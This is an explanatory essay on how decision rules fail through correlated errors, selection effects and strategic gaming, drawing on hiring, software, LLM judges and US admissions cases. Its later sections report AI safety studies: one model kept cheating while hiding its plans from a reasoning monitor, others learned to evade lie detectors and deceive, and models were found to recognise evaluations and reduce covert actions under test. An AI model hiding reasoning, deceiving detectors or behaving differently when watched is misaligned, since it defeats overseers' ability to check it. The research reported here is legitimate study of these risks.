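In the common-cause example, any two tests correlate at .58 among the unfit, so the three tests are worth 1.4 independent ones. But the formula describes the precision of an average and doesn't determine how well a rule that requires passing every test will perform. With the same pass rates and correlation, anywhere from 12.5% to 21.3% of unfit candidates could pass all three tests, depending on how the errors cluster.

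### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Engineers have tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and combining their outputs by vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

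Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

The students had worked separately, but versions from both universities shared faults. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is not true at limited numerical precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Competent people tend to make mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

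Some supporters of the voting method attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper had limited its conclusion to one application and had not claimed that voting is useless.

A recent repeat of the experiment supports both the finding and the caution. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which produced 48 programs good enough to test. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

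Voting still helped. In a million tests, single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three that voted failed 131 times. Most of this gain must have come from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Voting can't correct an error that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups failed 419 times.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of tasks by having twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that independent errors would have given, and the figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

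Rare failures are a further problem, because an experiment long enough to see them occur together may be impossible to run. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the level of reliability that life-critical software needs.

### AI judges that make the same mistakes

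Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, and sometimes have several of these judges vote. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. In one dataset of four-option questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

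This similarity distorts grades because a judge that grades by its own answers marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges favour models that resemble them, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. Using a judge from another company therefore does not guarantee an independent opinion.

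Several studies from 2026 show how this affects panels of judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) covers a panel that checked labels for online shopping, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors in three models' forecasts.

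| Panel | Members | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, models from seven families | 9 | .39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five open-weight models with two prompts each | 10 | .21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | .56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*, judge configurations | 21 | .36 | 2.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, forecasting models | 3 | .77 | 1.2 |

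Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at .1 to .3, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. If we apply the effective-number formula to that published range, three people would be worth about 1.9 to 2.5 independent forecasters.

When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, and people disagree about many of the sentences. Ambiguity is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since the correlations are similar in tasks with clearer answers.

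A panel sometimes beats its best member, but not always. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The *SynthAVE* panel did better than all of its members. A panel can also become more independent without becoming more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open-weight models to six leading ones, the effective number doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. This mixed panel was the most accurate of those tested on one dataset, but on another, the three leading models in the table did better by themselves (93.3% against 91.5%).

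### Safety methods with shared weaknesses

Methods for making AI models safe can also fail for the same reason. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives two extremes for ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and 10% of the time if they always failed together. Realistic cases lie between these extremes, but even a fairly rare common cause is enough to account for most of the risk of joint failure. If one condition defeats all ten safeguards and occurs 1% of the time, the chance of joint failure is at least 1%, which is 100 million times the figure for independent failures.

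Dung and Mai compared seven training and design methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the methods, which train a model on human ratings, another AI's ratings or a weaker supervisor's labels, are easy to add to current models. All three could fail if a model learns early to fake good behaviour, if judging an answer is no easier than producing it, or if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. A developer who uses all three therefore has less protection than if the methods failed independently.

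Debate and representation engineering seem to complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a model that feigns good behaviour. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, so it does not depend on a judge's ability to assess answers. Both could still fail if the trained behaviour doesn't carry over to new situations.

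These conclusions come from reasoning about the methods, not from measured failures. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Their summary table is also inconsistent with their text on whether another method, iterated amplification, is vulnerable to deception and collusion. Their analysis is more useful for choosing which combinations to test than for estimating how often the methods would fail together.

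### Three tries at one test

Allowing repeated attempts changes the decision rule even when the test and the pass mark stay the same. If a candidate can take a test three times and needs only one pass, this is the "any one pass" rule from the section on hurdles. If the attempts are independent, 65.7% of unfit candidates get through instead of 30%, and the odds that an accepted candidate is fit fall from 12:1 to about 6:1.

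Correlated errors limit this damage. If a fifth of the unfit always pass and the others pass each attempt 12.5% of the time, as in the common-cause example, 46.4% of the unfit pass at least once in three attempts. Correlation therefore raises the number of unfit candidates admitted when they must pass every test and lowers it when one pass is enough.

Repeating a drug trial quickly raises the chance of a false success. A useless drug has a 2.5% chance of succeeding in one trial by the usual standard. If a company runs ten independent trials of that drug, the chance of at least one success is 22%. A regulator who sees only a successful trial would treat it as strong evidence, so the regulator needs to know about the other nine.

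Retries can be useful if the pass mark allows for them. Suppose scores follow normal curves, as in the section on hurdles. If the mark is raised until an unfit candidate has only an 11.2% chance of passing a single attempt, the share of the unfit who pass within three attempts stays at 30%. The rule then rejects 2.1% of the fit, compared with 10% for a single attempt at the old mark. Averaging all three scores is better still, because it can reject the same 2.1% of the fit while admitting only 13.5% of the unfit.

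All these figures assume that the candidate stays the same between attempts. But an applicant may study, or a developer may repair a model, before trying again. If the candidate has improved, the later result is more relevant than the earlier one. However, the applicant or developer may have learned only how to pass that test, and the new score isn't enough to tell which happened.

### The best of ten

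Choosing the top scorer from a group has a similar effect to counting a candidate's best attempt. The top scorer is usually better than average, but has usually been lucky too. The chosen candidate therefore tends to turn out worse than their score suggested, an effect called the *winner's curse*.

Suppose that ten applicants take the four hiring assessments whose equally weighted sum has a validity of .42. Put both the sum and true quality on standard scales, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If both follow normal curves, the best of the ten scores will be 1.54 on average. The best prediction of a candidate's quality is

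expected quality = validity × score,

which gives .42 × 1.54 = 0.65. More than half of the winner's apparent lead is therefore error. Larger fields produce better winners, but they also increase the gap between score and quality.

| Number of candidates | Average winning score | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.36 |

Choosing the top scorer is still better than choosing at random, which would give an average quality of 0, but it is a mistake to treat the winner's score as their quality. If the job requires a quality of at least 1, the top scorer among ten applicants will meet that standard only about a third of the time, even though a winning score of 1.54 is well above it.

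When some candidates have taken better tests than others, correcting for error can also change the ranking, because ranking by raw scores favours candidates whose tests were less valid. A candidate who scores 2.0 on a composite with a validity of .42 has an expected quality of 0.84. One who scores 1.2 on a composite with a validity of .80 has an expected quality of 0.96 and is the better choice.

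An AI developer who trains ten versions of a model and picks the one with the best safety results faces the same problem. It may be worse than in hiring, because versions of one model probably differ less in true quality than ten applicants do, so luck accounts for more of the difference in their scores. The developer can get a fairer estimate by testing the chosen version again and using only the new results. But if the new tests share the errors that helped that version win, such as a blind spot, they will overstate its safety too.

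## Candidates that adapt to the rule

Luck and shared blind spots can mislead a decider even when nobody intends to deceive. Candidates also change their behaviour once they know which indicators decide the outcome, which can make those indicators much less valid. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

### Gaming and improvement

A candidate can raise an indicator by becoming fitter (*improvement*) or without becoming fitter (*gaming*). In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2019) gives the example of a borrower who spreads the same spending over several credit cards. This raises the borrower's credit score by lowering the share of available credit used on each card, but it doesn't make the borrower less likely to default.

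Suppose 1,000 candidates face a single test that passes 90% of the fit and 30% of the unfit. A coaching company now enables half of those who would have failed the test to pass it.

| | Fit accepted | Unfit accepted | Odds that an accepted candidate is fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coaching | 720 | 60 | 12 to 1 |
| Coaching that only games the test | 760 | 130 | 5.8 to 1 |
| Coaching that also makes the unfit people it helps fit | 830 | 60 | 13.8 to 1 |

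With either kind of coaching, 890 people pass, so only their later performance, not the pass rate, can show which kind it was. Before the coaching, a decider with a cost ratio of 8 could rely on the test, with a loss of 560 units. If the coaching is pure gaming, following the test leads to a loss of 1,080 units, and rejecting everyone would lead to a smaller loss of 800.

### Giving manipulable data less weight

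Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out how much weight a decider should give to an indicator that candidates can game. One of their applications is a college that awards scholarships on the basis of a test score. Let n be an applicant's underlying preparation, which the college wants to reward, g the applicant's ability to game the test, and w the weight the college gives the score. Applicants game more when the score matters more, so in the simplest version

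score = n + w × g.

Suppose that n and g are uncorrelated and that each has mean 0 and variance 1. The college awards w × score, which differs from n by w²g − (1 − w)n. The average squared error is therefore

(1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term is the loss from using the score too little, and the second is the loss from gaming.

A naive college studies scores from a time when nothing depended on them, finds that they match preparation perfectly, and sets the weight on them, w, at 1. Applicants then game the scores, and a new regression gives a best weight of 1/(1 + w²), which is 0.5 when w is 1. If the college keeps revising the weight and applicants keep responding, w settles at 0.68, where the regression gives the same weight the college is already using. But a college that can commit to a weight in advance does better by choosing 0.59.

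| Policy | Weight on the score | Best weight once the scores are in | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Naive | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Revise until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commit in advance | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

Setting the weight slightly below 0.68 loses almost no information, because 0.68 is the best weight for the scores applicants produce under it. The lower weight also reduces gaming, which more than makes up for the loss, so the awards become more accurate overall.

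The commitment is hard to keep because, once the scores are in, the college would prefer a weight of 0.74. If applicants expect it to switch to that weight, they will game more. Competition makes the commitment even harder to keep, since a college that deliberately underuses scores loses good students to rivals that don't. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competing colleges to end up at the less accurate weight unless they coordinate or a government intervenes.

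In this model, gaming does harm only because some applicants are better at it than others. If everyone could raise their score by the same amount, the college could subtract it. The advice to use less weight reverses in this example if the ability to prepare for a test is useful at college and makes up more than about 38% of what the college wants to reward. The best weight is then higher than the weight that settles. A college that wants to encourage studying may also prefer a higher weight.

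Frankel and Kartik call their model deliberately stylised, and the 9% reduction in error from committing applies only to this example. But the approach has some practical support. Ball cites a field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues in which a rule that accounted for manipulation did better than one that ignored it.

### Several indicators, some easier to game

Ball extended the problem to several indicators. In his model, an intermediary such as a credit-scoring company sees all of a borrower's data but gives the bank only one score. The bank could undo a uniform cut in the weights by reacting more strongly to the score, so the company gains only by changing the relative weights. The best score gives some indicators less weight than a statistician would, to discourage gaming, and others more, to keep the score correct on average. In the case Ball analyses most fully, an indicator's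 weight falls further below the statistician's when people differ more in their ability to game it.

Combining the data into one score helps because it hides the separate indicators from the bank, which would otherwise be tempted to reweight them. A bank that could commit to its own lending rule would do even better.

*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) finds another reason to reduce the weight on an indicator that merely correlates with quality. Even if candidates still game it just as much, the lower weight can make them compete harder on indicators that cause quality, which good candidates can improve more easily. The Intelligence Index's heavier weighting of tests with private content follows similar logic, since developers can't easily train on questions they haven't seen.

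### Composites and hurdles under gaming

A point gained on any indicator raises a composite score, so candidates put their effort where points are easiest to gain. Applicant 3 for the managerial post had a sum of 11, with scores below 3 on ability (2) and biodata (2.5). Suppose coaching or exaggeration costs $100 per point on the interview or biodata, and cramming for the ability test costs $1,000 per point. The applicant could then raise the sum to 13 by spending $200 on two interview points, but would have to spend $1,050 to reach at least 3 on every indicator ($1,000 for one point on ability and $50 for half a point on biodata).

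Separate cutoffs protect the employer here only because the applicant is weak on the test that is expensive to game. Applicant 4, whose only score below 3 is a 2 on the interview, could meet every cutoff by spending $100.

Applicants can now easily get good advice on where to put their effort. In a simulation, *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) asked how language models' advice on dividing effort between indicators compared with the theoretical best response. In most settings, the advice raised scores about as much as the best response did, although the models did not know the exact scoring formula. If every applicant used such advice, gaming might become more equal and easier to subtract from scores. While only some use it, it adds to the differences between applicants that make gaming harmful.

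### Passing each test without ever passing all of them

Hurdles taken one at a time have their own weakness. *Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) shows that a candidate can change to pass the first test, then change again to pass the second, and by then would fail the first if they retook it.

In their example, a candidate has two features, x and y, both starting at 0, and the effort of changing them is the distance moved. The first test requires 4y − 3x to be at least 1, and the second requires x to be at least 1. If the candidate must pass both at once, the shortest move is to x = 1 and y = 1, a distance of √2, or about 1.41. If the candidate takes the tests in order, it can raise y to 0.25 to pass the first, then raise x to 1 to pass the second, for a total distance of 1.25. It finishes with 4y − 3x = −2, so it would now fail the first test.

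The difference is small here, but it has no upper limit. In another of the paper's examples, passing both tests at once takes at least 300 units, while passing them in sequence takes 3. This can happen when the tests reward nearly opposite traits, as when an applicant claims to be cautious to one interviewer and bold to the next.

If raising a feature never hurts a candidate on any test, the sequence gives no such advantage. In the first example, a higher x helps on the second test but hurts on the first. AI developers face a similar conflict when one test requires a model to refuse dangerous requests and another requires it to be helpful. A developer might adjust a model to pass the first test, then adjust it to pass the second without noticing that it now fails the first. The developer can catch this by running every test again on the final version.

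Cohen and colleagues also propose defending against gaming by raising every cutoff by the most that a candidate could gain from it. This keeps out all unfit candidates, and no other set of linear cutoffs that does so admits more fit ones. However, fit candidates near the old cutoffs now have to game the tests to get in, and those who can't are rejected. The result assumes that the tests would be error-free without gaming and that candidates know exactly what each test requires.

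### Showing only the good results

Candidates can mislead by choosing which results to show, even if they alter none of them. *Identification Design* (2025) makes this point about researchers, who have reasons to disclose selectively even when everything they disclose must be accurate.

In theory, a decider can defeat selective disclosure by treating missing information with suspicion. Suppose applicants' scores are 1200, 1300, 1400, 1500 or 1600, all equally common, and a college assumes that anyone who withholds a score has the average, 1400. Applicants with 1500 or 1600 will then disclose. The average among the rest is 1300, and once the college assumes that instead, applicants with 1400 gain by disclosing too. This continues until only applicants with 1200 have nothing to gain by disclosing, and the college can treat a missing score as 1200. But the argument works only if applicants know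 how the college will interpret their scores.

A study of admissions at Dartmouth College suggests that many candidates don't adapt to the rule. Dartmouth stopped requiring the SAT or ACT, the standard American admissions tests, during the pandemic. The college gave Cascio, Sacerdote and colleagues anonymised records that linked applicants to their later undergraduate careers for *Report From Working Group on the Role of Standardized Test Scores* (2024). The researchers could also see scores that applicants had withheld, because colleges can get them after making admissions decisions (Barrington Hills Observer's *A top college reinstates the SAT and we commend them* (2024)).

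Many lower-income applicants to Dartmouth had withheld scores that would have helped them because they thought the scores were too low. Dartmouth reads scores in context, so a 1400 counts as a greater achievement when it comes from a school in a lower-income community with lower average scores (passage quoted by WBUR, 2024). This also partly corrects for unequal access to coaching. A follow-up paper, *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants* (Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, 2025), estimates that reporting scores multiplied the admission chances of high-achieving first-generation applicants by 2.4. Applicants chose whether to report, so other differences between those who did and those who didn't could explain part of the gap.

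Test scores explained 19.3% of the variation in first-year college grades, school grades 5%, and the two together 19.6% (validities of .44, .22 and .44), according to the National Test Prep Association's *Response to FairTest's Critique of the Recent Sacerdote et al. Research*. The association represents the test-preparation industry, which benefits when colleges require tests. The figures also cover only students who enrolled. Most of them probably had excellent school grades, and such a narrow range lowers the correlation between school grades and college grades.

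Underweighting test scores, as Frankel and Kartik advise, is different from making them optional. An optional score keeps its full weight for applicants who report it. For the rest, the weight moves to other indicators, such as counsellors' recommendations and admissions officers' ratings of personal qualities, which the Dartmouth researchers found to favour richer applicants (BestColleges' *Why Dartmouth College Is Requiring ACT and SAT Scores Again*). Dropping an indicator that candidates can manipulate helps only if whatever replaces it is more trustworthy.

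In February 2024 Dartmouth became the first Ivy League college to bring back its test-score requirement. Brown and Harvard followed within months, and Yale began requiring scores but let applicants submit results from other exams instead. Most colleges had not brought the requirement back at that point. FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing, counted at least 1,900 test-optional institutions, according to Good Morning America. The Dartmouth results may not apply to them. Gigafact (2024) cites research that found more diverse enrolment at 100 private universities after they went test-optional. It also cites a University of California programme that admitted more disadvantaged students on the basis of their high school grades, despite low test scores.

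### Twenty-seven versions on a leaderboard

AI developers have been similarly free to choose which results to show. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating, as *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test several private versions of a model before release and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 20 points better than it really was, an effect known as the winner's curse.

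Companies could also adapt their models to the leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that even limited extra data from Chatbot Arena could improve a model's performance on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, by up to 112% in relative terms. It attributes such gains to overfitting to the leaderboard rather than general improvement in the models. Chatbot Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

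If developers tuned the chosen version to the kind of prompt and answer that the site's users prefer, only a test they had no chance to tune for would detect it. Retesting the version on new users would not remove the effect of the tuning.

### Rejecting a model or training it to pass

A developer with a test for misalignment (a model's pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend) can discard models that fail it or train models to pass it. In the 2025 Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, MacDermott argues that discarding failed models preserves the test's value, while training models to pass it probably destroys that value.

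MacDermott supposes that 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, and that the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned and 900 misaligned, and 90 of each pass. So a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. That chance stays the same if the developer discards failures and tries new ideas until a model passes, because each attempt tests a new candidate rather than retesting one that failed.

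Now suppose the developer penalises models during training for failing the test, and a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass. Misaligned models then learn to pass but stay misaligned. Every model passes, so the probability that a passing model is aligned falls back to about 10%.

Discarding models has its own drawbacks. In this example, 18% of models pass, so the developer must train 5.6 on average to get one that does. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, uses an illustrative figure of $10 billion per training run. At that price, 5.6 runs would cost $56 billion. Developers also learn from each failure and adjust the next attempt, which gradually tunes their models to the test. MacDermott accepts this but argues that it is a much weaker pressure than training.

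The 50% figure also assumes that the training ideas succeed or fail independently, which commenters on both posts doubted. Suppose instead that alignment is equally likely to be hard, in which case no idea works, or easier, in which case 20% of ideas work. The first model still has a 10% chance of being aligned, rising to 50% if it passes. But repeated failures are evidence that alignment is hard. If the first ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the eleventh has only about a 19% chance of being aligned.

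According to the reply, training on a test is sometimes the better choice, because it may make more models aligned even though it weakens the test. The odds formula gives the size of the benefit needed to offset the weaker test. The second and third rows for training on the test are break-even cases.

| Use of the test | Aligned before testing | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Aligned among those that pass |
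|---|---|---|---|
| Only to reject | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| In training, no benefit | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| In training, test weakened | 25% | 3 | 50% |
| In training, test useless | 50% | 1 | 50% |

If training on the test makes it useless, the share of aligned models has to rise from 10% to 50% to match what rejection achieves. The reply suggests such a rise is more likely early in training, before a model is capable enough to fool the test.

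Experiments have found that training a model against a detector can make it either honest or evasive. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever a monitor found plans to cheat on coding tasks in its written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its plans in its reasoning. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave used a lie detector to help label training data. One training method produced honest models when the detector was accurate enough or when training kept the model close to its starting point, but otherwise could produce models that evaded the detector and deceived in more than 85% of cases. Another method kept deception below 25% with detectors of realistic accuracy.

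The forum post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues from such work that training on checks can help produce good behaviour. But a developer who trains on every available check has no independent way to find out whether the training worked. Leaving at least one good check, and close substitutes for it, out of training preserves an independent test.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it, even if nobody trained it to pass that test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They measured accuracy as the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5.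 Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Both were more accurate on tasks where an AI system takes a series of actions than on ordinary chats.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour, but if it does, the effect on a release decision could be large. Suppose an unfit model would normally have a 30% chance of passing, but it recognises half of the tests it would otherwise fail and behaves well on those. Its chance of passing rises to 65%, the same as with coaching that only games the test. Adding more tests that the model can recognise in the same way would help little.

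*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that recognising a test does affect how models behave. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness made covert actions less common. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. Both studies used models from 2025, and more capable models may recognise tests more often.

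## What outsiders can check and challenge

Hiding a decision rule makes it harder to game, but also makes it harder for anyone except the decider to find out whether it works. Arguments about transparency often go wrong because the word can mean four things: the decider has published the rule, the same file gets the same answer whoever reads it, rejected candidates receive a reason, or outsiders can measure how often the decisions are wrong. An organisation can provide any one of these without the others.

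### Four kinds of transparency

The table shows how much of each kind of transparency a decision rule makes possible.

| | Composite score | Multiple hurdles | Holistic judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule | Weights and cutoff fit on one page | Tests and pass marks fit on one page | The decider can list the factors but not their weights |
| Same file, same answer | Always, for the same scores | Always, for the same scores | Only as often as the readers agree |
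| Reason for the candidate | How many points short, and where | Which test the candidate failed | An explanation that nobody can check against a rule |
| Testable error rates | Anyone with past files and outcomes can rerun the rule | The same, but later results are missing if testing stopped at the first fail | Outsiders can study past decisions but can't rerun the readers |

The reasons an employer can give applicants depend on the decision rule, as the five applicants for the managerial post show. An employer who requires a sum of 13 can tell applicant 3, who has 11, that two more points on any indicator would have been enough. One who requires at least 3 on every indicator can tell applicant 2 that conscientiousness was the problem. One who goes by overall impressions might reject applicant 5, who has the highest sum but made a poor impression. That employer can write to explain the decision,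 but neither the employer nor the applicant can verify that the stated reason was the real one.

These ratings describe what is possible, which can differ from what organisations do. For example, outsiders can't check a composite score if the company keeps its weights secret. A formula also treats identical scores identically, but if one of the scores is an interview rating, a person's total may depend on who interviewed them.

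Error rates are the hardest to test, because nobody sees how rejected candidates would have done. The decider can estimate this by accepting a few of them by lottery. In the example of 1,000 candidates and one test, the test rejects 220, of whom 80 (36%) are fit. If the decider accepted 44 of the 220 at random, about 16 would be fit and 28 unfit, and the estimated share of fit candidates among those rejected would usually be within 13 percentage points of the true 36%. If accepting an unfit candidate is four times as bad as rejecting a fit one, the lottery adds a loss of 28 × 4 − 16 = 96 units to the 320 from the test's errors. A lottery is unacceptable where one unfit candidate could do enormous harm.

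### Two readers, one file

An organisation can measure its readers' consistency with a *noise audit*, in which several of them judge the same files independently. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe one at an insurance company in *Noise* (2021). Underwriters set premiums for the same written cases, and the researchers expressed the gap between each pair of premiums as a percentage of the pair's average. Executives expected a gap of about 10%, but the median was 55% (for example, premiums of $7,250 and $12,750).

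The lens model gives a sense of what such disagreement means for a yes-or-no decision. The manager in that example had a consistency of .7. Two such managers who share the same weights, and whose inconsistency is pure noise, will give ratings that correlate at .7 × .7 = .49. If the ratings follow normal curves and each manager accepts half of the applicants, the share on whom they reach opposite decisions is

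arccos(r) / π,

where r is the correlation between their ratings. At .49, this is 34%. About a third of applicants would get a different answer from the other manager. Even at a correlation of .9, the figure would be 14%.

A noise audit needs no information about outcomes, so an organisation can run one in a few weeks. For the same reason, it can't detect an error that all the readers share. If every underwriter overcharges the same kind of customer by the same amount, their quotes will agree and the audit won't reveal the error.

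Noise audits usually need the organisation's cooperation, but outsiders can sometimes run a related test without it. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, with names assigned at random. Résumés with typically white names drew calls 9.7% of the time, and those with typically Black names 6.5%. This method detects bias that employers share, but it covers only the first stage of hiring and works only where a made-up candidate can apply.

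### A points scale and a holistic review

American courts' rulings on whether a university may use race in admissions have depended partly on how the university combines evidence about applicants. In the Supreme Court case *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), two rejected white applicants challenged admissions at the University of Michigan's undergraduate college. Staff there scored each file out of 150, with up to 110 points for academic record and up to 40 for everything else. A score of 100 or more generally meant admission, and one between 75 and 89 meant delay or postponement. Members of underrepresented minorities received 20 points, Michigan residents 10, children of alumni 4 and outstanding essays up to 3.

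An applicant with 82 points from other sources would therefore get in with the minority bonus and face a delay without it. Athletes and applicants from disadvantaged schools could also receive 20 points, but nobody could receive the 20 points twice. The Court struck down the system by six votes to three. It objected that the college awarded the points automatically, after checking only whether the applicant belonged to one of the groups. It noted that an applicant with Picasso's artistic talent would get at most 5 points for it.

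The university had also set up a committee to read some files individually, but Justice O'Connor called it "a kind of afterthought" because the index decided most cases. Michigan argued that it had too many applications to read them all that way, and the Court replied that administrative difficulty did not make the system constitutional.

On the same day, in *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld the admissions policy of the same university's law school. The policy required staff to evaluate each applicant on all the information in the file, including a personal statement and letters of recommendation. Race could count in an applicant's favour but had no fixed value. According to the official summary reproduced by FindLaw, no single "soft" variable led to automatic acceptance or rejection.

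Justices Souter and Ginsburg dissented in *Gratz*. Souter argued that the college did with numbers what the law school did in its holistic review, and that the points did not stop anyone from competing on their other merits. He contrasted Michigan's frankness with "percentage plans", which guarantee places to the top students at every high school and so produce diversity without stating that aim. He wrote that equal protection should not become a contest in which "the winners are the ones who hide the ball". Ginsburg predicted that universities unable to use open preferences would get similar results through "winks, nods, and disguises", for example by encouraging applicants to write about their cultural traditions. Chief Justice Rehnquist answered that she was assuming universities would break the law and proposing to change the Constitution to match their conduct.

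The defence of individual review rests on the majority's concern that each applicant should be considered as an individual, so evidence that formulas are more accurate does not answer it. Individual review can also take account of who has already been admitted, which a fixed number of points can't. In the description of Harvard's process that the Court cited, the committee might prefer one Black applicant to another depending on how many similar students it had already admitted. A formula could recalculate the points as the class fills up, but it would lose much of the simplicity that makes a points scale easy to check.

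The two rulings left universities with a lawful process that outsiders could hardly check. Anyone who saw Michigan's scale, which the Court ruled unlawful, could argue that 20 points was too many. To find out how much weight the law school gave to race, an outsider would have had to obtain its files and estimate the weight statistically.

### Harvard's files and the 2026 data rules

Outsiders were able to check Harvard's admissions decisions only because a lawsuit gave them access to the records. Students for Fair Admissions, a group opposed to racial preferences, accused the university of discriminating against Asian American applicants. Its expert, the economist Peter Arcidiacono, and Harvard's expert, David Card, fitted statistical models to the same records. Arcidiacono found a penalty for Asian Americans and Card did not.

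The experts disagreed partly over whether to include in their analyses the "personal rating" that Harvard's staff gave applicants for qualities such as likeability and courage. Leaving it out would create a false penalty if the rating measured real differences, but including it would hide a real penalty if the rating was biased. A published formula would have settled how much the rating counted, though the experts could still have argued about whether it was biased.

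The trial judge sided with Harvard, but in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) the Supreme Court reversed that ruling and rejected race-conscious review at both Harvard and the University of North Carolina, partly because courts had no way to measure goals such as training future leaders. Holistic review itself remains lawful. Applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives, and a university may give them credit for qualities such as courage or determination, but not for their race. An outsider reading the admissions decisions can't easily tell whether an applicant got credit for such qualities or for race.

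The federal government has since tried to check by collecting data. In August 2025 President Trump ordered an expansion of the national college survey, and in December the Education Department opened the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS). FedScoop's *Education Department gives colleges three months to submit new admissions data* reports that ACTS asks for anonymised information on everyone who completed an application. Colleges must supply race, sex, family income, test scores and grades for the current year and six earlier ones.

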